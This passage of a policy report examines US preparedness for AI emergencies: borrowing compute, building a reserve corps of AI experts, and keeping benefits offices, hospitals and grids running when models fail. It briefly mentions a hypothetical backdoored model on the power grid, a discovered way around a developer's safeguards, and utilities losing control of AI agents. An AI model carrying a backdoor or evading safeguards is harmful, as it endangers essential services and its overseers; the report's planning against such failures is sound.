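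The Mercatus Center objected that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, because making companies disclose information has little to do with the law's traditional purposes of raising production, stockpiling and getting priority for physical goods. This objection is reasonable for the safety reports but weaker for the list of computing clusters, since officials need to know who has compute before they can sensibly place a rated order for it. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The Commerce Department can still survey the industry under the Act, but such surveys are too slow for an emergency.

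The government can also use the Act to pay for new capacity. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The full $150 million would cover the $104 million yearly bill in the blueprint example for about 17 months.

All of these powers expire if Congress does not renew the Act in time. It lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, but the law firm Haynes Boone says they can arguably still place rated orders under an umbrella contract that already had a rating. An agency that had signed and rated such a contract with a cloud company before a lapse would therefore have a good argument for ordering computing power under it if an emergency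 came during the lapse.

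## Who would respond, and how could they be called up?

Borrowed chips are of little use in an AI emergency without people who know what to run on them, just as ventilators were of little use in 2020 without staff. Most people with the right skills work outside the federal government, whose faster hiring routes still usually take three to six months. One proposed remedy is a reserve corps of vetted and trained people who have other jobs but whom the government can call up in an emergency. President Trump ordered one in June 2026. In early December, officials mistakenly published its draft recruitment page online.

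### Eight kinds of skill

In its November 2025 report on surge staffing, LawAI sorts the people who could help into eight categories. The tasks in the table are examples, and several come from the report's scenario of a compromised AI system on the power grid.

| Category | Example of emergency work |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Examining a model's internal workings for a backdoor |
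| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Attacking a copy of a stolen model to learn what it can do |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Working out how several AI systems are setting each other off |
| Engineering and hardware implementation | Moving a service to other machines, or shutting it down safely |
| Adversarial defence | Blocking inputs that attackers have designed to fool a model |
| Application-layer security | Stopping misuse through the apps that customers use |
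| Data integrity and forensics | Searching logs and training data for tampering |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Designing manual overrides and advising when to use them |

The grid scenario alone calls for at least four kinds of expertise. Responders would have to search the system's logs, trace how the developer built and installed the model, look inside it for the backdoor, and design overrides for the operators. A hundred excellent red-teamers could not do all of this, so the number of people on a reserve's list is a poor guide to what it can do.

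Some emergencies also need a person who can explain one field to specialists in another. The government has many cybersecurity specialists, but few of them also know AI, and one official told LawAI that the cyber agencies were acutely short of people who could manage projects combining the two. Specialists usually need longer to develop a shared technical language than a crisis lasts, which is a good reason to have them practise together beforehand.

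### Where the people work

The leading AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, who know the newest models because they work on them every day. Few are likely to take a permanent government job. Mahmood reports that the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000 a year, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops at $195,200 and the executive scale at $250,600.

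Staff from other groups are easier to borrow. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND already work for the government, and many of their staff hold security clearances. Non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research specialise in testing and controlling AI systems, but they are small. University researchers are less likely to hold shares in an AI company, but they are spread across many departments and are not used to emergency work. Some independent researchers have only a bachelor's degree, and federal recruiters who expect advanced degrees may overlook them.

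The government has some experts of its own, including CAISI's small team of model testers and researchers at the Energy Department's national laboratories. One of LawAI's interviewees thought the laboratories were less short-staffed than other agencies. The National Security Agency has an AI Security Center, but its size is secret. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an "AI Corps", and some have since left.

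Nobody has a complete list of these people. GAO found in 2023 that the Defense Department had trouble identifying even its own AI workforce. LawAI therefore recommends that each agency start with an inventory of its staff's skills and clearances. This would be fairly quick and would show what the agency needs to bring in from outside.

Many AI researchers in the US could not do secret work in an emergency, because only US citizens can get a full security clearance. Non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. But some emergency work doesn't require clearance, such as testing a publicly available model or checking a software fix. One federal hiring rule allows agencies to appoint non-citizens when they cannot find qualified Americans, and a reserve could have a section for this work that doesn't require clearance.

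### Four routes into government

LawAI identifies three existing hiring routes as the most useful in an emergency, along with contracting.

| Route | Who can use it | Main limit | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange assignment | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Excludes for-profit companies | Three to six months, sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Cannot do regular employees' work | Possibly short, but internal reviews add delay |
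| Schedule A appointment | Almost anyone | Version for urgent needs ends after 60 days | Weeks to months |
| Contract | Companies and other organisations | Officials must make the decisions | Weeks to two months under an existing contract |

Exchange assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let the two sides split the cost as they like, so a university could keep paying a researcher it lends for three weeks. But the law excludes independent researchers and the AI companies, where most of the experts are. Lawyers on both sides have to agree on terms, and an agency cannot certify a new lender until that lender has a particular person to send. The lender can also end the assignment at any time, so a university under attack could call its expert home when the government needed her.

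An agency can appoint an expert or consultant from any employer, including an AI company. Someone who works only when called can stay appointed indefinitely, and one who waives government pay can keep drawing a salary from the company. But experts are not allowed to do the work of the agency's regular employees or fill in during a staff shortage, which is what a surge is meant to relieve. Perversely, an agency that builds up its own team of model testers narrows the work it can give to outside ones.

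Schedule A is a collection of exceptions to normal competitive hiring. The exception for a "critical hiring need" has no such restriction on the work, and LawAI thinks an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks. However, the appointment lasts 30 days, and the agency can extend it only once, for another 30. That would be enough time to respond to a short cyberattack, but if a faulty model took six months to replace, the team would have to leave after two months.

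The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the government's hiring rules, can create new versions of Schedule A without going to Congress. A version for AI emergencies with a longer time limit would be one of the easiest improvements to make. It would not solve the pay problem, because the hiring agency must pay Schedule A employees on the ordinary scale and has no way to share the cost.

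Contracts avoid many of the hiring rules. An agency can sign an umbrella contract with several firms in advance and order work under it when an emergency comes. Experts told LawAI that such an order takes weeks, or at most one to two months. Without an umbrella contract, an agency would need several months or more to set one up, although it can skip full competition when the need is urgent and compelling. Existing contracts may not help much. LawAI judged that Alliant 2, a large contract for AI and other new technology, was mainly for improving agencies' everyday computer systems.

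Contractors also cannot make decisions on the government's behalf. They can advise that a model is unsafe, but an official has to decide whether to switch it off, so the agency needs employees of its own who know enough to question the advice.

### Clearances

A Secret clearance takes several months on average. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours and employers. Some agencies let people start on an interim clearance, which can save several months, but others restrict interim staff too tightly for them to do much useful work.

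Even someone who already has a clearance may wait weeks or months for a second agency to accept it. Agencies also apply the standards differently. Some have almost no tolerance for past drug use, while others disregard it after a few years. LawAI suspects this discourages applicants from places such as Silicon Valley.

Most of the wait for clearances can happen before an emergency. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost just over $1 million, which is very little compared with losing six months in a crisis. The reserve would have to keep its members' access active, because a contractor whose access to classified information has been inactive for more than two years needs a new clearance.

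New arrivals also need building passes, laptops and accounts, which normally take a few weeks to arrange. Even a reservist with a clearance would still be waiting for a login when a short cyberattack ended, so the agency should issue all of these in advance and require reservists to use them during exercises.

### Advising on a rival's model

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or rights to future shares. Criminal law bars federal employees from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. A permanent employee can sell the shares to avoid this conflict, but few people would do that for three weeks of service.

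The usual answer is to make reservists "special government employees", a status for people whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. They face lighter ethics rules and can keep their normal salary. But the criminal ban still applies to them, and so does a permanent ban on later representing anyone before the government in the same specific matter. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interpret the permanent ban cautiously and say that staff who return from such service cannot work on the same matter at the university at all, so a researcher who volunteers could lose a project.

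Barring people from cases that involve their own employer's model is not enough. Suppose an engineer at one AI company advises on whether to shut down a competitor's model. If the government shuts it down, her company may gain thousands of customers who need a replacement. Whether that effect is direct enough to make her advice illegal would depend on the case, but officials would have good reason to discount what she says.

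Agencies can issue waivers or keep a reservist away from particular documents and meetings. These arrangements take time to write, so ethics lawyers would have to prepare them for each major company before an emergency. The rules may also limit a reserve less than they appear to. Engineers who built a faulty model will probably work on it anyway, as employees of the company. The government mainly lacks people who can check what the company tells it, and those people should come from outside the company.

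### What a reserve corps would look like

LawAI calls a national AI reserve corps the most comprehensive remedy. The government would vet and clear specialists from companies, universities and non-profits in advance, and they would train together regularly. When called up, they would become special government employees for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

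Job protection matters because a company under attack will want to keep its security staff. American law generally gives military reservists the right to return to their civilian jobs after service, and Congress extended similar protection to FEMA's reservists in 2022. Without such protection, an AI reservist would rely on the employer's goodwill. Some people would choose to stay and defend their own company even if their jobs were protected.

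LawAI suggests that the corps could be based in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST, the standards agency that contains CAISI. The White House could coordinate agencies most easily, but its offices usually lack the staff and money to hire many people. NIST has the testers but little else at the scale the corps would need. The Energy Department looks like the strongest candidate because its laboratories have AI researchers, large computers and long experience with secret work, though Homeland Security has closer ties to the companies that run essential services.

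A corps that worked only in emergencies would be fairly cheap. The top rate for an expert appointment was about $163,000 a year in 2025, or roughly $627 per working day. If 200 reservists trained for 20 days a year at that rate, their pay would be about $2.5 million. Calling up 84 of them for 30 days would cost another $1.6 million. Equipment, exercises and staff to run the corps would add to this, but even a total several times higher would be small compared with the cost of reserving computing power.

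### A part-time reserve and retainer contracts

Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, proposes a reserve whose members would also work in ordinary times. It would be an offshoot of the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025 to place cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. Members of the "Tech Force Reserve" would keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Mahmood wants Congress to give the Pentagon $100 million for a pilot, covering pay and security clearances. At the expert rate, that would pay for about 1,150 people working the full 130 days.

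Regular work would keep reservists' accounts active and teach them how an agency operates, much better than an annual exercise could. But a reservist who had already worked 100 days would have only 30 left when an emergency came. Someone who unexpectedly exceeds the 130-day estimate does keep the special status for the rest of that year. NSCAI, a federal commission on AI and national security, earlier proposed a civilian digital corps whose members would work at least 38 days a year, about what a part-time soldier serves. That would leave up to 92 days for emergencies.

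Recruitment may be easier than the difference in pay suggests. The Tech Force received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But an expression of interest requires no commitment, and the total is weak evidence of how many applicants have the rarer skills or could leave work at a day's notice.

A retainer contract is the main alternative to a corps. The government would pay a firm or research centre to keep named experts ready, under what LawAI calls "zero-hour" arrangements. The contractor would handle recruitment and pay, and its staff would mostly be exempt from the ethics rules for federal employees. Officials would still have to prevent the contractor from using its position to win later contracts.

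But a security firm's other customers are likely to call during the same attack, and the firm may have promised them all the same team. A retainer should therefore name the team's members, limit how many other clients can claim them and let officials test the firm with unannounced calls. Retainers suit research centres and specialist security firms better than AI companies, which are unlikely to rent out their best researchers in a crisis.

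### scout.gov

The current federal plan comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM could meet that deadline without enrolling anyone. The memorandum does not set the reserve's size, pay or budget.

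The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term again, so it assigns the job to nobody. The definition covers AI systems that malfunction, come under attack or lose data. It does not clearly cover a well-functioning AI system that someone uses to attack a hospital. (The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which may say more.)

On 1 December 2026, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment site at scout.gov. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) summarises a report by The Washington Sun, which obtained screenshots. The site sought technology workers from private companies who would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. Their advice would cover where advanced models were reliable, where the models failed and how this affected critical systems.

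Applicants had to be US citizens with security clearances. If they needed a clearance before applying, the reserve could start quickly, but it would exclude most people at the AI companies who have never done secret work. The site's description suggests a panel of advisers more than a team that would search logs or repair systems. Advisers could help a general decide whether to trust a model, but someone else would have to do the hands-on work in most of the eight categories.

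An OPM spokesperson told The Washington Sun that staff had published the draft in error and that it reflected the president's order. Officials said volunteers would never advise on matters involving their own employers, and according to the site, OPM was still working on conflict-of-interest rules with federal ethics officials. Members would probably be special government employees, a status also used in DOGE, the cost-cutting campaign led by Elon Musk that drew heavy criticism over ethics. Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said "It has been tried, and it has been difficult," and warned that strict rules apply even to unpaid roles.

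Other critics pointed to staff cuts. Wolfram reports that the administration has pushed thousands of full-time technology workers out of federal jobs, and that more than a thousand people have left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called a reserve of temporary advisers a "band aid". A few hundred part-time advisers could not replace a thousand full-time staff, and they would be less useful with fewer employees left to brief and direct them.

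The reserve may also be short-lived. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* points out that it has no dedicated money and no basis in law, so the next president could drop it. The group, which campaigns on AI policy, wants Congress to create a cleared reserve through the annual defence bill. Meanwhile the president floated a separate "AI Force" in September, comparing it to the Space Force but giving few details, according to Graham (2026), in *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*

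### 200 names, 84 people

A reserve will always have more members than can respond. In a hypothetical corps of 200, 40 percent work for companies that the emergency affects. Those 80 people are either busy at work or barred by a conflict of interest. Of the remaining 120, 30 percent, or 36 people, cannot leave their jobs for other reasons, such as having patients, students or a critical system to look after. That leaves 84 who can respond.

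If those 84 work around the clock in three equal shifts, 28 are on duty at any time. To get 200 people into service at the same rates, the corps would need about 476 members.

The proportions would also change with the emergency. If investigators had to exclude everyone who worked for any AI company, including rivals, and that was 70 percent of the corps, only 42 people could serve. Some skills would also lose more people than others. Suppose 25 members specialise in application-layer security, a field that depends heavily on private companies, and 20 of them work for affected firms. After 30 percent of the other five dropped out, the government would have three or four specialists left.

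The same person may also be on several lists. A security engineer could belong to the federal corps, a state's volunteer team and a contractor's retainer, and each would count her as available. The government could avoid this double counting by asking members to declare their other commitments every year and setting the order in which organizations may call on them. Regular call-up drills would give a better estimate of how many people would respond than either of the invented percentages, especially if members did not know the date in advance.

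### Lessons from cyber reserves

Some governments already keep reserves of people to respond to ordinary cyberattacks. Estonia has a volunteer cyber unit within its Defence League, a part-time national defence force. The unit grew out of cyberattacks in 2007 that disrupted government, bank and news sites. Its members mostly work in civilian jobs, train together and can help the authorities in a crisis.

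Michigan founded a civilian cyber corps in 2013 and recruited about 100 volunteers. At first they could act only if the governor declared an emergency, which ruled out most attacks on a town or a school. A 2017 state law let the corps help local governments, schools, businesses and other organisations that asked. An AI reserve could have the same problem if only the president could activate it, because many incidents would do real damage without seeming to justify a national emergency.

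The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, created by a law that took effect in February 2025, consists of private security companies under contract. The EU's cybersecurity agency received €36 million to run it for three years, or €12 million a year to cover the whole union. If governments do not need all the emergency help the EU has paid for, they can use the rest for security tests and other preparation, which is a sensible way to keep the retainer from looking like waste in a quiet year.

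These examples show that a government can organise such a reserve, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would perform in a large emergency. Members of these reserves deal with conventional attacks, and a good network defender may not know how to find a backdoor in a model. But if most AI emergencies are cyberattacks that ordinary good practice can stop, a federal AI reserve might need to call up more security staff than AI researchers.

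### Would permanent staff be better?

Full-time employees can act at once, know their agency's systems and have no other employer to favour. They also do useful work between emergencies, such as testing new models. If the government has only a few million dollars to spend, hiring ten more testers may do more good than keeping a list of 200 people it may never call.

LawAI argues that permanent staff alone cannot meet the need. A team of 84 on the highest executive salary would cost about $21 million a year, several times as much as training the 200 reservists in the example. The federal government could afford this, but the salary is about half what the median engineer in the industry earns, and the government cannot offer it for most technical posts. Permanent staff may also fall behind, because AI changes so quickly that someone who left a leading company three years ago may never have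 worked on anything like the model that has failed.

Cost is a less convincing reason for a reserve than knowledge. The government already pays some specialists more than the normal scale, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a separate pay system for AI staff in national security, along with scholarships in return for government service. But higher pay would not give government employees the daily access to unreleased models that AI company staff will have. A reserve is one way for the government to borrow some of those staff.

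Reservists would still need permanent colleagues, however. Under the expert and exchange routes, reservists can lead projects but cannot supervise federal employees. Permanent staff would also have to choose which of the eight skills to call up, judge conflicting advice and take over when the reservists leave. They would have to cover the first hours of an incident too, because few reservists could leave another job in time to help with one as short as the PyPI attack.

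## What would keep essential services running without the affected AI systems?

People who depend on a benefits payment, a hospital or the power grid cannot wait while specialists work out what is wrong with an AI model. A service that uses such a model therefore needs a fallback system, which is a separate manual or technical way to keep running when staff cannot use or trust the model.

AI outages in 2026 lasted from about half an hour to almost three weeks. On 3 September, a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for 34 minutes, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The longest outage followed a US government order on 12 June that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The US government just forced Anthropic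 to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

### How long can a service be down?

The current federal guide to this kind of planning is NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010). It has planners set three limits:

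- The **maximum tolerable downtime** is the longest a process can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable.
- The **recovery time objective** is how soon each system behind that process must be back. It is normally shorter, because staff need time to catch up afterwards.
- The **recovery point objective** is how far back the restored data may date from, and so how much recent work the organisation can afford to lose.

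In one of NIST's examples, an office can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 30 hours without preparing reports. The government's essential functions must resume within 12 hours and be able to run from another site for up to 30 days. Thirty days would have been long enough for the June ban, but not for a faulty model that took six months to replace.

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a day. An AI model decides 8,000 of them, and 50 staff decide the other 2,000, or 40 each. If claimants can wait five working days and the office needs two of those days to catch up, a replacement for the model must be running within three.

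The limit on lost data needs rethinking for AI, because an ordinary breakdown can destroy whatever staff entered since the last backup, whereas a faulty model may leave every record in place but make some of them wrong. If the fault began ten working days before anyone noticed, the office has 80,000 decisions that may be wrong. Rechecking them at 40 a day each would occupy all 50 staff for 40 days. If the office records which version of the model made each decision, it can recheck only those from the faulty version.

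NIST also sorts standby sites by how ready they are. A cold site has space, power and communications but no computers. A warm site has some or all of the equipment, and a hot site has all of it plus the staff to run it. For an AI model, the cold equivalent would be only a signed contract with a second supplier. The warm equivalent would be a second model that staff have tested on past claims, and the hot equivalent would be one that already decides some claims every day. Faster recovery costs more, so NIST advises weighing that expense against the cost of a longer disruption.

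### Five fallbacks, in order

| Fallback | What to prepare | What the office loses |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the same model | Supplier's promise to keep it available; old settings | Recent improvements |
| Another company's model | Contract, data permissions, rewritten instructions, tests | Some accuracy; staff do not know its typical errors |
| Smaller model on local machines | A stored copy, computers, people who can run it | Accuracy on hard claims; perhaps volume |
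| Ordinary software | Written rules that staff keep up to date | Claims that depend on reading letters or notes |
| Manual work | Trained staff, paper forms, access to records | Most of its speed |

Returning to an earlier version is usually quickest, because the office's instructions were written for that version or a similar one. The June order named only two models, so Anthropic's customers could presumably use its older ones. But an office that reaches a model over the internet cannot store a copy, so its contract must require the supplier to keep the old version running. It may also be hard to tell which version is safe. One of the Claude break-ins went unnoticed from January to August, and a flaw could similarly go unnoticed in several versions.

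Another company's model helps when the problem is with the supplier. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June during a dispute over whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). A replacement can be useful without matching the original. If it could reliably decide only 60 percent of the benefits office's claims, 100 staff would be needed to decide the remaining 4,000 a day.

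A smaller local model would keep working through an internet failure or an order to switch off hosted models. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies abroad, gives related advice to power plants, waterworks and other industrial operators. It suggests they ask vendors whether a product can run on site without a constant connection, and insist on controlling when to disable the product's AI features.

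Ordinary software can decide simple claims by fixed rules, but someone has to update it whenever the law changes. A calculator with last year's benefit rates would miscalculate payments for thousands of people. Manual work needs the least technology, though NIST considers it typically acceptable only for short disruptions.

The right order depends on what has failed. If attackers are inside the office's own network, every option that uses its computers is suspect, and staff may have to go straight to paper. Industrial operators should skip the first three options because CISA wants their AI systems to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and judges that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Cilluffo and Sellers (2026), in *The president has called for AI leadership*, warn that losing control of AI agents at a utility could, in extreme cases, leave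 it unable to restore power. Manual controls are therefore useful only if they do not pass through the AI system.

CISA also advises operators to set thresholds in advance for when to stop using AI. If the benefits office checked 200 random decisions a day and normally found four errors, its plan might require it to switch away from the AI at 12 errors. Without a threshold, a manager would have to decide under pressure whether to stop a system that does the work of 200 people.

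### Why two suppliers can fail together

If two suppliers are each down 1 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each supplier's downtime, the overlap rises to more than nine hours.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time on the morning of 3 September, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls unusual. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic had agreed in May to run Claude on Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of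 a common cause. Claude also runs on other companies' machines, but an office with Claude as its main model and Grok as its backup might have lost both that morning.

An office that had chosen this pair in April could not have known about the shared data centre, so contracts should require suppliers to tell customers about such changes. Willison (2026) points out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that SpaceX also reserves the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The maker of the backup model could then interrupt the main one.

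ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that some users suspected people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. OpenAI blamed a routing error for the first disruption that day, which makes overload a less likely cause of that one, but such a rush remains a risk in any large outage.

Two suppliers that use different data centres may still use the same chips, and a flaw in the chips' software could force both to shut down for repairs. Their products may also be built on the same base model. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a warning from Americans for Responsible Innovation that AI is "concentrated among a handful of foundation models", so one attack could spread across several sectors.

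Even separately built models make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A benefits office therefore cannot assume that a decision is right just because its backup model agrees.

Ordinary software can also link otherwise unrelated organisations. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The June order could have had a similar reach. It followed the discovery of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. If officials had agreed and treated both companies alike, customers would have lost the obvious replacement too.

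The plan for calling in staff can fail along with the model. A Microsoft outage on 11 November interrupted the company's email and Teams messaging as well as its AI assistant, Copilot (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). An office that relied on all three would need its staff's phone numbers on paper. Agreements between neighbouring offices to share work can also fail if both use the same model, because both would need help on the same day.

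### When people took over by hand

On 23 December 2015 hackers took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Workers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Zetter reports in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (Wired, 2016) that every customer had electricity again within six hours. The attackers had damaged the software in equipment at 16 substations, and more than two months later workers still had to operate the breakers there by hand.

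Ukraine's operators could recover quickly because their equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. Zetter notes that many American grid systems have no manual backup. The case is also a poor guide to office work, because one crew at a substation can restore power to thousands of homes, while a claims officer who decides a case helps one household.

Hospitals are a closer comparison, since doctors and nurses treat patients one at a time. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, studied Medicare patients at American hospitals hit by ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays. The hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when it began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100.

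Sending patients elsewhere moved part of the problem to other hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two emergency departments in San Diego near a hospital group that was attacked. During the attack, the median wait at the two departments rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled.

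Losing a single AI tool would probably do much less harm than a ransomware attack, which can cut off a hospital's access to records, laboratory results and scans at once. The difference in harm will shrink as hospitals use AI for more of their work.

### Do people keep skills they rarely use?

CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but gives no measurements. One of the few measurements comes from Poland, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4 percent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The two groups of patients were different, so skill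 loss may not explain the whole drop.

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the automated displays. By analogy, a benefits office should spend less practice time on filling in forms and more on judging whether the evidence supports a claim.

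Agencies may not have the staff to practise at all. At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work unsupervised only with minimal privileges and on networks that the agency had analysed and continuously monitored. A Customs and Border Protection official at the same event still wanted humans in the loop.

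Rojas was talking about routine supervision, but a manual fallback needs far more people. If one person can check 200 of the model's decisions a day, 40 people could review all 8,000. Deciding the same claims from scratch would take 200 people. An agency that cannot afford 40 reviewers is unlikely to have 200 people to decide claims.

### 250 people for 10,000 claims

Without its model, the benefits office needs 250 people to decide 10,000 claims a day, with each person deciding 40. It already has 50, so it must find 200 more. The table shows what happens if fewer are available.

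| Extra staff | Decisions per day | Backlog after 5 working days | Backlog after 12 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 48,000 |
| 150 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 24,000 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The June ban lasted about twelve working days. If only half of the extra staff were available and the outage continued, someone who applied on the twelfth day would wait another eight working days for a decision. Lost skills would make this worse. If each person handled 30 claims a day instead of 40, the same 100 people would leave a backlog of 60,000.

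Once the model is available again, the 100 extra staff would need another 12 working days to clear the 48,000 claims, and their usual work would meanwhile be delayed. The model could clear the claims faster if the office bought extra capacity, but only after someone had confirmed that it was working properly.

The office can reduce the harm by deciding urgent claims first. If 4,000 of the 10,000 claims come from people who cannot otherwise pay for food or rent, 100 staff could decide them all on the day they arrive. That requires only 50 extra people and a way to identify urgent claims without the model, such as a box on the form.

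### What is a fallback worth?

Paying 200 people to be on standby full-time would cost $20 million a year, at $400 a day for 250 days. If they had other jobs and practised two days a month, it would cost $1.92 million.

Suppose the office has a 10 percent chance each year of losing its model for 12 working days. A second company's model covers four out of five of these outages, which leaves a 2 percent chance each year of needing the manual route. The 200 people would then prevent an average of 1,920 late decisions a year, at a cost of $1,000 for each one prevented. Spending $1,000 may be reasonable when a family faces eviction, but it is a lot for a claim that can wait. The office might therefore train only the 50 people it needs for urgent claims, at $480,000 a year.

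If keeping the second model ready cost $300,000 a year, each late decision it prevented would cost about $39, compared with $1,000 for the manual route. Without the second model, the manual route would be needed five times as often, and its cost per late decision prevented would fall to $200. An office that cannot find an independent second supplier therefore has a stronger reason to train more people for the manual route.

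On practice days, staff can also decide real claims that the model has already decided, and any disagreement may reveal an error. NIST wants agencies to test their plans and staff every year under conditions close to normal operation. The benefits office could switch the model off for a day. If only 100 of the 200 people turned up, 4,000 claims would be late, but the office would have found the shortfall in a test.
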